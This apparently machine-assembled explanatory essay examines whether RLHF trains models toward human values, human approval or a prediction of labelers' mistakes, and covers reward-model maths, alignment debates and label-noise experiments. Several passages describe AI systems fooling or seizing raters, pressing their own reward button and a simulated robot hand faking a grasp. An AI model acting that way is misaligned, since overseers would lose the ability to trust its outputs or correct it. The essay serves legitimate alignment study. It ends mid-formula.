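# What training on human feedback selects: human values, human approval or the labeler's predicted judgment

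## What can a model learn from human ratings?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' answers. People compare answers that a model has written, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well on those predictions. Developers rely on this method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

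A high rating may mean that an answer is good for people, only that people would approve of it, or only that the particular rater was likely to pick it. These usually coincide, so the same ratings fit all three explanations. A long-running objection to training on human ratings is therefore that it is not obvious why it should produce a model that aims at what is good for people.

### From raw text to rated answers

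Training a language model starts with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and trains the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change its prediction error, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a good assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues observed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

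"Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" introduced InstructGPT, a retrained version of OpenAI's GPT-3. After pretraining, OpenAI fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, people who write or rate outputs for training. The labelers wrote sample answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers.

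Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs) and trained a reward model on the pairs from about 33,000 prompts. This model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, and its 31,000 or so prompts carried no human labels at all. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the algorithm changed the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. The researchers also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model:

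R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities of that answer under the current model and the fine-tuned model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty helps keep the current model from producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

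For the largest InstructGPT model, this final stage took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. That small share suggests that feedback steers a model that already exists, but the figure is from 2022, and developers have since put a growing share of their computing power into the later stages of training.

Developers have also added other training signals. In mathematics, they can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, without asking for anyone's opinion. AI models now do some of the rating too, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Mostly, the same question then applies to the AI rater, since people still have to train or instruct it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgments remain critical at every stage, from curating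 the data to auditing the finished system.

### What the reward model fits

The usual formula for a reward model comes from a 1952 statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, for turning comparisons into scores. The probability that a labeler prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that the labeler picks a is 50%. If a scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training minimizes −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over all the pairs. This loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it two points below. Gradient descent reduces the loss by raising the scores of chosen answers relative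 to rejected ones.

The recorded choice is the only thing from the outside world that enters this calculation. The calculation has no term for whether the chosen answer was true, or for what the labeler would have picked with another ten minutes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says that its reward model predicts the odds that a summary is the better one "as judged by our labelers". The scores also have no absolute meaning, since adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer may just be the less incorrect of two incorrect ones.

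In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to a single labeler to save money. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some groups of labelers and tested them on others. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of the unfamiliar group 70% of the time. So the reward model seems to learn mostly what labelers have in common and little of any one person's quirks, but what labelers have in common can include their mistakes. The researchers wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

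### Three things a rating could track

Suppose a housing association sends its tenants a three-page notice. Rents will rise by 4% in April for new tenants, but the board has put off the decision for existing tenants until June. A labeler has about a minute to compare two summaries of the notice. The first states crisply but wrongly that rents go up 4% for all tenants in April. The second is accurate but takes two clumsy sentences. The labeler skims the opening page, spots "4%" and "April", and picks the first.

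The second summary is better in terms of human values, meaning what is actually good by human standards, whether or not anyone notices. An existing tenant who relies on the first will budget for a rise that may never come, which is bad for the tenant even if nobody traces it to the summary.

Human approval is what people would endorse given what they can see and know, so it can be more or less informed. A tenant who has seen only the two summaries would probably approve of the crisp one, but would not after reading the notice. If people had enough information and time to think, their approval should come close to human values, and some philosophers would say the two become the same. Approval and values differ most where people cannot check what they are approving.

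The third candidate is predicted labeler judgment, the output that this particular rating process will give, including its mistakes. In this example, it favors the crisp, false summary. To predict it well, a model has to account for the labeler's taste, the one-minute time limit, the written instructions and perhaps the layout of the screen. A close parallel for questions of fact is the "human simulator", a model that gives the answer a human would believe instead of the answer its own information supports.

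| Standard | If one summary is garbled | If one summary is crisp but false |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | prefers the readable one | prefers the true one |
| Approval, having read the notice | prefers the readable one | prefers the true one |
| Approval, having seen only the summaries | prefers the readable one | prefers the false one |
| Predicted labeler judgment | prefers the readable one | prefers the false one |

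Ratings can distinguish the candidate concepts only if the dataset includes pairs like those in the right-hand column. Without such pairs, all the concepts would predict the labels equally well.

Approval and the labeler's output are different things, even though the last two rows of the table match. Approval is an attitude that people would hold under some stated conditions, while a label records a single choice made at work. The labeler in the example might well reject that choice in the evening, after reading the notice properly. Instructions can also lead labelers to reward answers that users wouldn't approve of. When a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors and possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that such hedging arose partly because they had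 told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Few users would endorse that answer, yet a labeler following the instructions might have rated it highly. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* points out that even one person's preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number.

Real labelers may well hurry. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 60,000 comparisons of summaries and got what they called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked the results very much. The researchers suggested that this might be because copying is an easy way to be accurate, or because some labelers checked for copying as a fast test of accuracy. They warned that good ratings from the same labelers show only that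 the model fits the ratings, not that the ratings capture "what we really care about". When choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired labelers only 46%. Stiennon and colleagues later narrowed this sort of gap by training labelers closely and monitoring them, and reached 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on a choice between two summaries. The 46% and 77% figures are not directly comparable, since chance gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two, but careful management evidently helps.

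On confident falsehoods, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred more assertive outputs, that assertiveness distorted their judgment of errors, and that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factuality. Raters still face time pressure. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human supervisor as fast becoming the weak link, with models producing longer and more complex outputs and learning the supervisor's hurried errors of judgment through training.

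### Having a concept and aiming at it

A model can represent a concept without pursuing it. For example, language models trained only to predict text learn to distinguish positive from negative sentiment well enough that very few labeled examples can turn them into sentiment classifiers, but this does not make them write positively. Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human comparisons of how positive different continuations of book passages were and trained a version of GPT-2 on them. People then preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. The researchers thought the model's existing concept of sentiment might be one reason so few comparisons were enough.

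The clearest statement of the distinction is in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre imagined giving a powerful AI a trillion examples of situations he would call happy, from picnics to reading on a rainy day, and asked whether it would learn a "pretty good" concept of happiness. Wentworth split this into two questions: whether some of the AI's internal cognition is "structured around a human-like concept of happiness", and whether the AI has "an internal planning/search process which uses the concept as a target" and which then drives its behavior. He guessed yes to the first and no to the second. He thought the AI would form the concept even without labels, because learning to predict the world would be enough. But he expected that heavy training on human ratings would leave the AI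 aiming at its own concept of "the rating process itself".

Wentworth's two questions are both about the inside of the AI, so he disagreed when Tyre took them for the familiar contrast between outer and inner alignment. That contrast is between a feedback signal outside the AI (does what people want maximize it?) and what the AI ends up optimizing for. Wentworth granted that a planning process with a concept plugged in as its target may be a poor description of real models, but he used it because it makes the meaning of "aligned to a concept" clear. He said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose claim about the predictable errors of human raters had prompted the conversation, would disagree with his first answer and say no to both questions.

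Saying that training "selects" human values or approval is shorthand for a claim about where gradient descent ends up. Each step adjusts the parameters toward a lower loss or a higher reward, without comparing candidate goals and picking one. Two models with different aims can give the same answers on every training prompt, and so get the same scores, even if they would behave differently on new prompts.

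Three years before the dialogue, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth himself had set out the hope that the objection challenges. Neural networks trained to predict data often represent a complicated thing, such as a tree, in a simple way, sometimes with a single neuron. A pretrained model might represent human values in a similarly simple form. If so, light training on human feedback could score well just by using that existing concept, provided the ratings are too noisy for training to pick up the details of the rating process instead. Wentworth put the chance that the simple form exists at about 70%, the chance that later training finds it if it does at 10 to 20%, and the chance that the whole path works in the short term at roughly 10%. Broader optimism has spread since then. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, which disputes that optimism, reports that the researcher Adrià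 Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough.

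## Why might the labeler's judgment fit the ratings better than human values do?

Wentworth hoped in 2020 that light training on human feedback would settle on a concept of human values that the model already had. The main objection is that a model of how the labeler produces ratings can fit them better. A rating depends on what the labeler sees, believes and clicks, so a mistake at any of these steps can change it. A model that represents all of these steps can therefore predict some ratings that a model of good answers would get wrong.

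### From the strawberry to the button

Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an undated article from a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment, works through a simple case. A developer wants an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of a webcam. To teach the AI what counts, one person places various objects on the pedestal. A second person watches and presses a button whenever there seems to be a strawberry on it. The button presses are the labels, and they come at the end of a causal chain:

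strawberry farm → strawberry → first person carries it over → strawberry on the pedestal → second person sees it → second person judges it to be a strawberry → second person presses the button

The developer cares whether a strawberry is on the pedestal, but the training data record only whether the button was pressed. Several other concepts would predict the presses about as well, so the AI could instead learn "objects from strawberry farms", "objects that make the second person think of a strawberry" or "any event that ends with the button going down".

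Concepts near the end of the chain have an advantage in explaining the labels. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither strawberries nor the person's beliefs explain that label, but a model of what pushes the button can, because it can include the banana peel. If someone puts a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal, a concept about the person's beliefs predicts the press, while the concept "strawberry" doesn't.

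"Whatever gets the button pressed" can fit the labels better than "strawberry" does, but not worse. It already covers real strawberries, since they cause people to press the button, and it can also cover banana peels, which "strawberry" can't. Arbital concludes that if an AI understands the whole chain well enough, the most accurate model of the labels will always be whatever makes the button go down. "Always" seems too strong for a dataset without slips or fakes, where all these concepts fit equally well. Even a single slip among thousands of labels would hardly justify adopting a different concept to explain it.

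More data usually helps settle what a word means, but here it can make things worse because the new labels come through the same button. An AI could test whether "strawberry" includes plastic ones by making one. The person would be fooled and press the button, and the experiment would support the wrong concept. If the AI built a small robot to press the button, that would also count as a positive example. The developer could give a third person an override button, but the AI could then model and fool that person too.

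In the article's example, an AI that understands fruit but not psychology has no concept of the second person's beliefs, so it may learn "strawberry" and behave well. It can learn the better-fitting concept only once it understands people. Good behavior from a weaker system is therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one will behave. Language models probably already understand many ordinary beliefs and tastes well enough to learn the better-fitting concept, since much of their training text is about what people think and like.

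### Yudkowsky's claim about human raters

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about human feedback in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The piece lists reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the thinking that people can, to kill everyone. In item 20, Yudkowsky wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The explanation that best predicts their answers therefore also predicts these errors, including the extra-high scores that raters give to the cases that fool them. An AI that learned the ratings faithfully would misrepresent what people want.

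A learner gains from modeling the raters only if their mistakes can be described compactly. If most of the mistakes came from a few habits, such as trusting a confident tone, a short description would cover hundreds of labels. If the mistakes had nothing in common, describing them would take as much space as listing them one by one.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth pointed out that item 20 by itself is compatible with an AI that sees examples of happy and unhappy people and learns to make people happy. Yudkowsky doesn't expect that to happen, but for reasons he gives elsewhere on the list. In item 16, for instance, he argued that training hard on an exact objective doesn't give a model an internal goal that matches it. His example was evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without producing humans who explicitly pursue that.

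Item 20 is a claim about which explanation best fits the data, and it leaves open whether training finds that explanation. This distinction matters little for a reward model, because it is trained to predict labelers' choices. For the language model that then learns from the reward, Wentworth argued separately that whenever high ratings and human happiness conflict during training, a model that pursues high ratings will earn more reward than one that pursues happiness. In practice, a reward model usually provides the scores, so this holds only for labelers' mistakes that the reward model has learned, plus any new ones it makes.

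### Outright wins and ties

The objection has two versions, depending on whether labelers make mistakes. If they make predictable mistakes, their judgment fits the labels better than human values do. If they make no mistakes, the two fit equally well.

Wentworth argued that even if the raters were omniscient, pursuing human values would fit the training data only as well as pursuing good ratings. Tyre had suggested that perfect knowledge would solve the problem, since the ratings would then always match what the raters were trying to point at. Wentworth agreed "roughly speaking", but said that if happy humans and "ratings indicating happy humans" always went together in training, the data would not determine which of them the AI ended up wanting. Something else would have to decide it, such as which concept is simpler. Tyre asked how the two could differ if they always gave the same outputs.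 Wentworth answered that they would match during training, but he expected them to generalize differently afterwards.

One way to measure how much better the labeler's judgment fits when there are mistakes is description length. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a list of 10,000 pairs of answers, and Ana wants to tell Ben which answer the labelers chose in each pair, using as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. She first sends a rule that predicts the choices, then whatever Ben needs to work out the actual choices from the predictions. If the rule gave a choice probability p, encoding that choice takes −log₂ p bits, so more probable choices take fewer bits. The better theory of the labels is the one with the shorter total message, including the rule itself.

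Suppose that labelers pick the better answer in 9,800 pairs and the worse one in 200. Under the theory "human values plus noise", labelers choose the better answer 98% of the time, and nobody can tell when they will slip. Each correct label then takes about 0.029 bits and each mistake about 5.64 bits. The average per label is

H(0.02) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.141 bits,

which comes to 1,414 bits for the whole set. A theory of the labeler that predicts all 200 mistakes needs no such corrections, but its rule is longer. It wins if the extra part of the rule takes fewer than 1,414 bits.

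The 1,414 bits are about 177 characters of plain text, which is more than enough for "if both answers take over a minute to read, pick the one that sounds surer". Ben must already know what those words mean. A model that had to learn the concept of sounding sure from scratch would need far more than 1,414 bits, but a pretrained language model probably already has it.

Real mistakes are less predictable. Suppose 250 of the pairs set a confident falsehood against a clumsy truth, and labelers get 200 of these wrong and everything else right. Even a good theory of the labeler can't predict which 50 they will get right. It can only give each of these pairs an 80% chance of a mistake, so recording which ones the labelers get wrong takes about 180 bits. This still saves 1,234 bits compared with "values plus noise".

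The saving depends on the number of labels and on whether the mistakes follow a pattern:

| Labels, with 2% mistakes | Room for a longer rule if every mistake is predictable | Room if mistakes are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 bits | none |
| 10,000 | 1,414 bits | none |
| 1,000,000 | 141,441 bits | none |

With 100 labels, the theory of the labeler can be only 14 bits longer than the theory of human values before it loses its advantage. That is less than two characters of text, so a shortage of data might protect the intended concept. If the labelers' mistakes are random, the theory of the labeler can't be any longer, however many labels there are. Ana could send Ben a list of the 200 pairs that the labelers got wrong, but the list would take about 1,409 bits, roughly what it saved. Purely random mistakes therefore give the labeler's judgment no advantage over human values, and something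 other than the data has to decide between them.

The calculation shows how strongly the labels favor one explanation over another. Gradient descent doesn't add up bits this way, and a learning method with a strong inductive bias could still learn the explanation that fits less well.

### Many rival concepts

In the example, the labeler's judgment is the only alternative to human values, and a model would have to build it from parts. A reader who commented on *Alignment By Default* thought the situation was worse. In this reader's view, an AI that is extremely good at prediction will have a concept of what people say about values alongside its concept of human values, or more likely several, one for each of various groups. If the training data come from what people say, these concepts will match the data much better. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one fits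 better than human values do.

Wentworth basically agreed. He wrote that this was exactly why he expected the hopeful path to fail even if models do represent human values in a simple form, and he confirmed that it was basically the source of his 10 to 20% estimate that later training would find that form. The optimistic post and the objection to it are therefore closer than the post's title suggests. Wentworth had already written in the post that any process for collecting data on what people want is at best a proxy, and that most training objectives are so poor that even a little data would distinguish them from human values.

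The chance that some rival concept fits the ratings better than human values do depends partly on how many rivals there are. If each of 20 rivals had an independent 10% chance of fitting better, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower because concepts of what different groups say overlap heavily, but adding rivals can't reduce it.

A rival concept that the model already has, such as "what this sort of person approves of", may need no longer a rule than human values do, because singling out either one from 1,000 concepts takes about 10 bits. Then even the 14 bits from 100 labels could be enough to favor the rival. But a ready-made concept is unlikely to match one particular rating process exactly. "What people applaud online" might predict some of the labelers' mistakes while adding others that they never make, and it would beat human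 values only if the first effect were larger.

In the same discussion, Wentworth said he thinks the concepts useful to a predictive model are usually well separated, though he called this nonobvious and did not argue for it there. If he is right, human values may have fewer concepts close to them than the reader feared. But he added that most simple proxies are so bad that some other natural concept is probably closer to them than human values are. For the proxy "things people say are ethical on Twitter", he suggested that the closer concept would have something to do with signaling.

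### Does training end up with the concept that fits best?

Tyre doubted this step. He argued that early in training, an AI won't have a clear picture of how raters work and will learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people. These lessons might become established before the AI has a detailed model of the rating process to use instead.

He noticed that this hope depends on an intermediate amount of generalization. An AI that learns that stabbing, shooting and freezing people are all bad has to generalize at least as far as "violating someone's bodily autonomy is bad". Otherwise it will treat any method that training missed as allowed. But it must not generalize so far that it concludes these acts are bad because raters mark them down, since that rule won't protect anyone once the AI can control the raters.

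Wentworth replied that training might well give an AI a built-in urge not to hurt people, but he expects advanced AIs to rely on urges less than humans do. He thinks an AI is general only to the extent that it works by modeling the world and searching for plans that serve some internal concept. Tyre was not fully convinced. He said that GPT-4 was already fairly general, and he guessed that it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than to a planner.

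This disagreement matters more for the language model than for the reward model. A reward model doesn't plan, and it can work well using rules of thumb such as "confident answers get picked". On Tyre's view, the trained language model could still keep some early, simple lessons that fit the later ratings less well. The 2023 dialogue offers no experiment on how often that happens.

### Random mistakes and regular ones

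People who doubt the objection often point out that neural networks can learn surprisingly well from data with many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one. At that level, only about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 by chance, but their best network identified 91% of new digits correctly. With ten randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one, a network reached 85% accuracy on a set of small color photographs in ten categories.

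The writer Zack Davis has used this result to challenge Yudkowsky's argument. He asks why biased human ratings should cause anything worse than a small drop in performance if networks can learn digits when wrong labels vastly outnumber right ones.

Random wrong labels pull a network toward all ten digits at once. These pulls roughly cancel, leaving a small pull toward the correct digit. The network needs enough data to detect that small pull. Rolnick and colleagues found that reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

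Other experiments used less even noise, in which wrong labels favored particular digits, such as those that networks most often confuse with the correct one. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, performance hardly changed as long as the correct label stayed the most common by at least a small margin. In all these experiments, though, a wrong label could depend only on which digit an image showed. A 7 might be labeled 1 more often than 4, but every 7 had the same chance of being labeled 1, so the experiments did not test errors that are more likely on some images of a digit than on others.

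Human mistakes, unlike random ones, follow patterns. Many people write a 7 with a bar through it. Suppose a labeler who has never seen this style marks every barred 7 as a 4 and gets everything else right. If barred sevens make up 2% of the images, then 98% of the labels are correct, far more than in the noisiest experiments, and most sevens are still labeled 7. Yet a network that fits these labels well will read barred sevens as fours, because there are no correct labels for barred sevens to outweigh the wrong ones. Collecting more labels from the same person would only strengthen the error.

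The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the correct label is still the most common one for each recognizable kind of case, which the overall share of wrong labels doesn't settle. In the housing example, the correct labels would outnumber a few slips by tired labelers on an easy pair of summaries. If most labelers choose the crisp but false summary whenever the source is three pages long, however, the wrong label is the most common one for that kind of pair, and averaging over more labelers won't help.

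In expecting a small drop in performance, Davis also assumes that the bad cases will come up only as often as they did in training. They will come up more often when the model selects answers for high scores. Suppose that 2% of the answers a model might write are confident falsehoods that labelers would rate above everything else. If the model writes 100 independent answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, the chance that it keeps one of these falsehoods is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

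The noise result answers part of the objection. Labelers in the InstructGPT project often disagreed with one another, but to the extent that their disagreement was random, it would not have led the model to learn about labelers instead of good answers. Rolnick and colleagues said they assumed that the bad labels came from a random process, not an adversary. An experiment to test the objection itself would need labelers who make regular mistakes. Arbital suggested a toy model with a simulated labeler who sometimes errs in a regular way and a button that the AI can learn to press directly.

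Whether a mistake counts as random also depends on the predictor. If a model can't detect the pattern behind labelers' errors, they are effectively noise to it, and modeling the labeler doesn't help it fit the ratings. Some researchers hope to rely on this. In 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collected eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed that human raters make systematic errors but called the point misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the errors that remain. Another agreed with the literal claim but was unsure whether people could build enough self-correction into the most important parts of human feedback. Some of the eight worked from short summaries of the arguments, and the summary of item 20 included only the claim that raters make systematic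 errors, so these answers don't clearly show what the respondents thought of the catastrophe Yudkowsky expects.

The hope is reasonable, but the overseer would have to stay ahead of each new model, because a new model may easily detect a pattern that its predecessor couldn't distinguish from noise.

### How regular are raters' mistakes?

How strong the objection is in practice depends on how many labeling mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) provides some of the most direct evidence, since its annotators judged errors differently depending on how assertive the text was. A language model can easily detect an assertive tone, so a short rule would cover this sort of mistake. The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' work who liked copied sentences may be another case, if they were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

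In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to evaluators as if it had grasped the ball. Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake from that camera angle. The mistake was therefore consistent, and training found it without a sophisticated model of human psychology.

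People can also be predictably wrong about their own experience. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth gave the example of a day at a theme park, where standing in line takes up about 95% of the time but only about 30% of what he remembers afterwards. People who rate such days from memory will tend to rate them too highly, and a model could learn to predict this error. Wentworth also recalled from a textbook on well-being that people's ratings of an activity before, during and after it match poorly. He was working from memory and did not report a measurement, but his example shows that ratings can fail to reflect what is good for people even when nobody is trying to fool the rater.

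More recent work focuses on tasks that people find hard to judge at all. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss using AI agents for safety research. They single out tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is "systematically flawed", such as deciding what experiments on today's models imply about a more advanced one. They argue that an agent trained on flawed judgments of such work will make mistakes of its own, and that these will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

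Bowkis and colleagues draw their main evidence about human judgment from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. Examples like this make it plausible that experts share mistakes, but they don't show what fraction of today's training labels are wrong in a predictable way. Bowkis and colleagues also note that a task can lack clear criteria and still be easy to judge, like saying whether a picture contains a bus. A low error rate on easy tasks therefore reveals little about hard ones. In the same dataset, the labeler's judgment could fit the ratings about as well as human values do on easy questions and clearly better on hard ones.

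Agreement among labelers can't provide the missing number either, since labelers can share mistakes as well as good sense. The gap that Ziegler and colleagues found between researchers and hired labelers can't provide it, because the labelers may have had regular habits or may only have been less consistent. Telling these apart requires checking the labels against a more reliable standard, such as the judgment of someone who has had plenty of time to read the whole source. That is practical for a three-page notice about rent, but nobody yet has a reliable standard for the research judgments that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

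## Could sparse ratings and a ready-made concept favor human values?

A pattern in labelers' mistakes affects training only if the ratings contain enough evidence of it. A small or noisy set of ratings may contain too little, yet still show roughly what people want. A weak signal, meaning one that is scarce, noisy or given by a less able supervisor, could then be safer than a strong one. The hope in *Alignment By Default* depends on this possibility.

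### Wentworth's window

Wentworth's scenario starts with a pretrained model that already represents human values in some simple way. Developers use a flawed process to collect data on what people want, but Wentworth supposes that the data are so noisy that human values fit them anyway. Many other concepts fit them too, including an exact description of how the developers collected the data. The developers then train a system that can draw on the pretrained model's concepts. It can score well by using human values as a proxy for the ratings, which reverses the usual worry that ratings will serve as a proxy for human values. If all goes well, the noise keeps the system from ever learning that a description of the collection process would score better.

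One reviewer of the post compared this to meeting someone who doesn't speak your language and points at two power outlets in turn. You would assume they mean power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver, though both meanings fit. A second reviewer argued more generally that labels are scarce but ordinary observations are plentiful, and that a model needs fewer labels to learn the labeling rule if the features it learned from observation make that rule short to state. The reviewer added that the model would still need some labels, and those could mislead it.

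The data have to be good enough to point to human values but not good enough to reveal the details of the rating process. Wentworth warned that "this window may not even exist".

Counting bits, as in the example of Ana and Ben, gives a rough estimate of the window's size. Suppose human values are one of 1,000 ready-made concepts, so singling them out takes about 10 bits, and describing the labelers' habits takes another 500. Labelers choose the better answer except in 2% of pairs, where a habit leads them to choose the worse one. The window opens once using "human values" to predict the labelers' choices saves more than 10 bits over random guessing, and closes once also predicting the habit saves more than 500 further bits.

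| | Window opens | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| No random mistakes | 12 labels | about 3,500 labels |
| Each choice also has a 20% chance of flipping | 39 labels | about 21,000 labels |

A set of 100 labels falls inside the window in both cases, while a set of 10,000 is past it in the first case but still inside it in the second. Noise helps because it hides the habit more than it hides the values. Every wrong label is evidence of the habit when there are no random flips, but with them only about one wrong label in 13 comes from the habit.

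The 500-bit figure is invented, so the real upper edge of the window could be almost anywhere. But InstructGPT's rankings give at least 200,000 pairs, well past the upper edge in both rows, though pairs from the same ranking partly repeat each other. If the model also had a ready-made concept that matched the labelers' habits, there would be no window, because that concept would take only 10 bits to specify, the same as human values.

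Theory gives some support to the idea that a model can avoid learning its supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, note that a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. This is less reassuring when the student is very capable, because it can represent more of the errors. Still, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) describes settings in which a strong model learns the right rule from plentiful, nearly random labels, even though it could have imitated those labels perfectly.

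The evidence is better on where the window begins. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two-choice questions. They compared accurate labels with labels from a much smaller model, priced at a tenth as much. With money for about 650 cheap labels, buying only those worked best and gave about 70% accuracy. With money for about 4,100 accurate labels, buying only accurate ones worked best and gave 87%. In between, a mixture often won, because the cheap labels improved the model at first and then added little.

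Stronger models needed fewer labels. On a broad set of exam questions, ten accurate examples were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92%, while 1,024 did not reliably bring out what the 8-billion-parameter Llama knew. Mallen and Belrose caution that differences in how OpenAI trains its models could explain part of this. If the trend is real, stronger models need fewer labels to pick up the intended concept. They probably also need fewer labels before they start predicting the labeler's judgment instead, since a model that understands people better needs fewer bits to describe a labeler's habits. These experiments measured what a model knows, which may differ from what it would pursue.

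### Is the right concept ready-made?

Wentworth later said he was confident that models learn simple concepts of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less confident that they learn a simple concept of human values, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. He said almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction.

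The reviewer who discussed power outlets distinguished two meanings of "human values". The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, which the reviewer doubted anyone could recognize from ten examples. The second is whatever people mean when they use the phrase. A model trained on human language surely has this second concept, and developers might not need labeled examples to find it. But the reviewer called the concept a mess of contradictions, and expected that an AI maximizing "human values" in the average YouTube video's sense would produce displays of virtue and little actual good. The easiest concept to find may therefore be closer to human approval than to human values.

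The reader who had warned Wentworth about the many rival concepts also suggested temporarily removing the model's concepts of what people say, then training it on the ratings. Those concepts might be easier to locate than human values. In the example above, removing them would raise the number of bits needed for the nearest rival from 10 back toward 500 and reopen the window. The reader did not expect this to work, and there are reasons to agree. A language model learns about values largely from what people say about them, so removing its concepts of what people say could damage its concept of values. Long training could also rebuild the removed concepts, since they help predict ratings.

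Trial and error may not make the plan work either. Wentworth imagined developers trying various objectives and keeping the AIs that seemed to do what people wanted. The failure he most expected was selecting AIs for looking right. Each trial is in effect another round of ratings, so it adds to the evidence that the noise was supposed to hide.

### Would an early lesson last?

Even if the labeler's judgment eventually fits the ratings better, a model might find human values first. A reader who summarized the 2020 post suggested that a model can quickly learn to behave well by using the ready-made concept, and might discover the less natural goal of matching the ratings only later. The same reader then doubted this, because people write a great deal about how developers train AI, and a pretrained model may therefore know the rating process well before anyone rates its answers.

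Tyre's version of the hope in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* needed an AI to generalize as far as "violating people's bodily autonomy is bad" but not as far as "raters mark this down". He assumed that training would heavily penalize an AI for, say, seizing the raters and forcing them to press thumbs-up. Wentworth answered that the penalty could teach either lesson. An AI that understands its training can reason that if it seizes simulated people, the real raters outside the simulation will give it a bad score. It therefore behaves well, and training strengthens that reasoning. Once the AI is deployed and can reach the real raters, the same reasoning favors seizing them. This can happen without the AI lying or planning ahead, as long as it accurately understands how it earns its score.

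Wentworth's more general answer was his point about reward: wherever the two conflict, pursuing ratings earns more. A toy model shows how long a head start could survive this. Suppose that a model's behavior mixes two tendencies, one that follows human values and one that follows ratings. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the second by e^Δ, where Δ is the extra reward it earns on average. If human values start 99 to 1 ahead, the two tendencies are level after

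t = ln(99) / Δ rounds.

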